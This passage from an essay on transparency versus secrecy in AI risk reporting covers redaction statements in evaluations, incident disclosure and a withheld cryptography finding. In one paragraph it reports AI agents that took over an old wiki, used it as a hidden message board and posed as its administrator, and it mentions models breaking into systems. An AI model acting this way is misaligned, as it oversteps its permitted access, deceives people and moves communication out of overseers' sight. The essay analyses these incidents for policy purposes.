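METR's terms partly protect readers against this by letting METR disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, apart from the exceptions it notes, nothing important to the conclusions had been redacted. Readers can use such a statement to judge how far to trust the rest of the report, and it reveals nothing to an attacker.

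The researcher Ajeya Cotra would still object. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Her objection is especially strong for AI. Engineers already know roughly how a colleague certifies a pressure tank, but the evidence behind an evaluator's claim that a company's models are probably safe also teaches everyone else what a good evaluation looks like.

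Companies publish incidents unevenly too. Anthropic described in detail how it had searched its records for break-ins by its models, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company notified everyone affected. By contrast, OpenAI seems to have known for many months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki before this became public in September, according to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026). The agents used the wiki as a message board while working on tasks, at times posing as its administrator. Other developers could have spent those months checking whether their own agents were doing the same.

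### A warning without a name

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing what unreleased models could do. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

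They did say that the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, that they pose no immediate threat to the public, and that they do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. This divides the information fairly well, because defenders can move to the new standards without knowing how the old ones fail, just as people living near a chemical plant can shut their windows without knowing which tank has leaked.

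But migration takes time, and a hospital that does not know which algorithms are weak cannot tell which of its systems to move first. Anthropic and OpenAI, which can tell, have brought their migration forward to the first half of 2027 and will finish critical systems earlier.

The missing details also caused confusion. On 2 December, three federal bodies announced that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The warnings rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The two statements may well be consistent, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but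 the public could not check. It helped that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid, as The Record reported.

The secret may not last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others could too, and now they know there is something to find. If five other groups each had a 20 per cent chance of finding the same flaws within a year, the chance that at least one would succeed is

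$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

These numbers are guesses, but they show why withholding the details makes sense mainly as a way to give the hospital more time. If the hospital doesn't use that time, it gains very little from the secrecy.

### Who reads what, and what it costs

One regime can be both open and secret if it decides separately for each fact who may see it. Several arrangements do this, and each has a drawback for somebody.

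A regulator can limit what it reveals by answering only narrow questions. EPA, for example, has a system that lets people check whether an address may fall within a plant's danger zone. But a family can't tell from a yes whether to prepare for a fire or a cloud of chlorine, and a patient attacker could trace the edge of the zone by checking many addresses.

Reading rooms make it slow to collect sensitive information in bulk, and staff can check who is reading it. But a facility's neighbours have to spend time travelling to them. EPA admits that even large states have few reading rooms and that most are far from the communities at risk. For AI, a secure room could let approved researchers study a company's full test results, but a researcher who cannot take data away cannot easily repeat the analysis.

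Under tiered access, a fire crew could see the exact contents of every tank while the public sees a summary. Giving more people access makes a leak more likely, and restricted information is useless if nobody is there to read it. In a 2023 survey, states reported 2,554 active local emergency planning committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, so information reserved for the committee might reach no one in roughly a third of cases. Agencies can also fail to pass information on, as they did before the 2013 explosion in West, Texas.

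A joint regime could keep reports confidential and publish summaries of them. American pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes names before it publishes the lessons. People report more when they expect no punishment. But NASA's confidentiality does not cover crimes, and a joint regime would need a similar exception. A developer's employee who reports a strange break-in may not know whether it was an accident or a colleague's crime, so the law should protect her for reporting honestly in either case.

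The other cost is that the public has to trust the summary. An outside reviewer can help by reading both versions and stating whether the omissions change the conclusion, as METR does. The company should not be able to veto that statement. Even without a veto, the company can put pressure on the reviewer if it both pays the reviewer and controls access to the secrets.

**Delayed publication** lets a company fix a weakness before describing it publicly. Everyone else with the same weakness remains exposed in the meantime, and the company has an incentive to keep finding more to fix so that it can put off publishing. A regulator should therefore set the publication date when it receives the report, and make the company justify any extension.

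For AI incidents, the closest equivalent to the plant's neighbours is the owners of systems a model might break into. Within hours of an attack, they need to know which addresses the model used, which accounts it took over and what code it left behind. Sending these details privately would help them find an intruder without telling everyone else how to repeat the attack. The public can wait longer for a full account, provided someone other than the developer sets the deadline.
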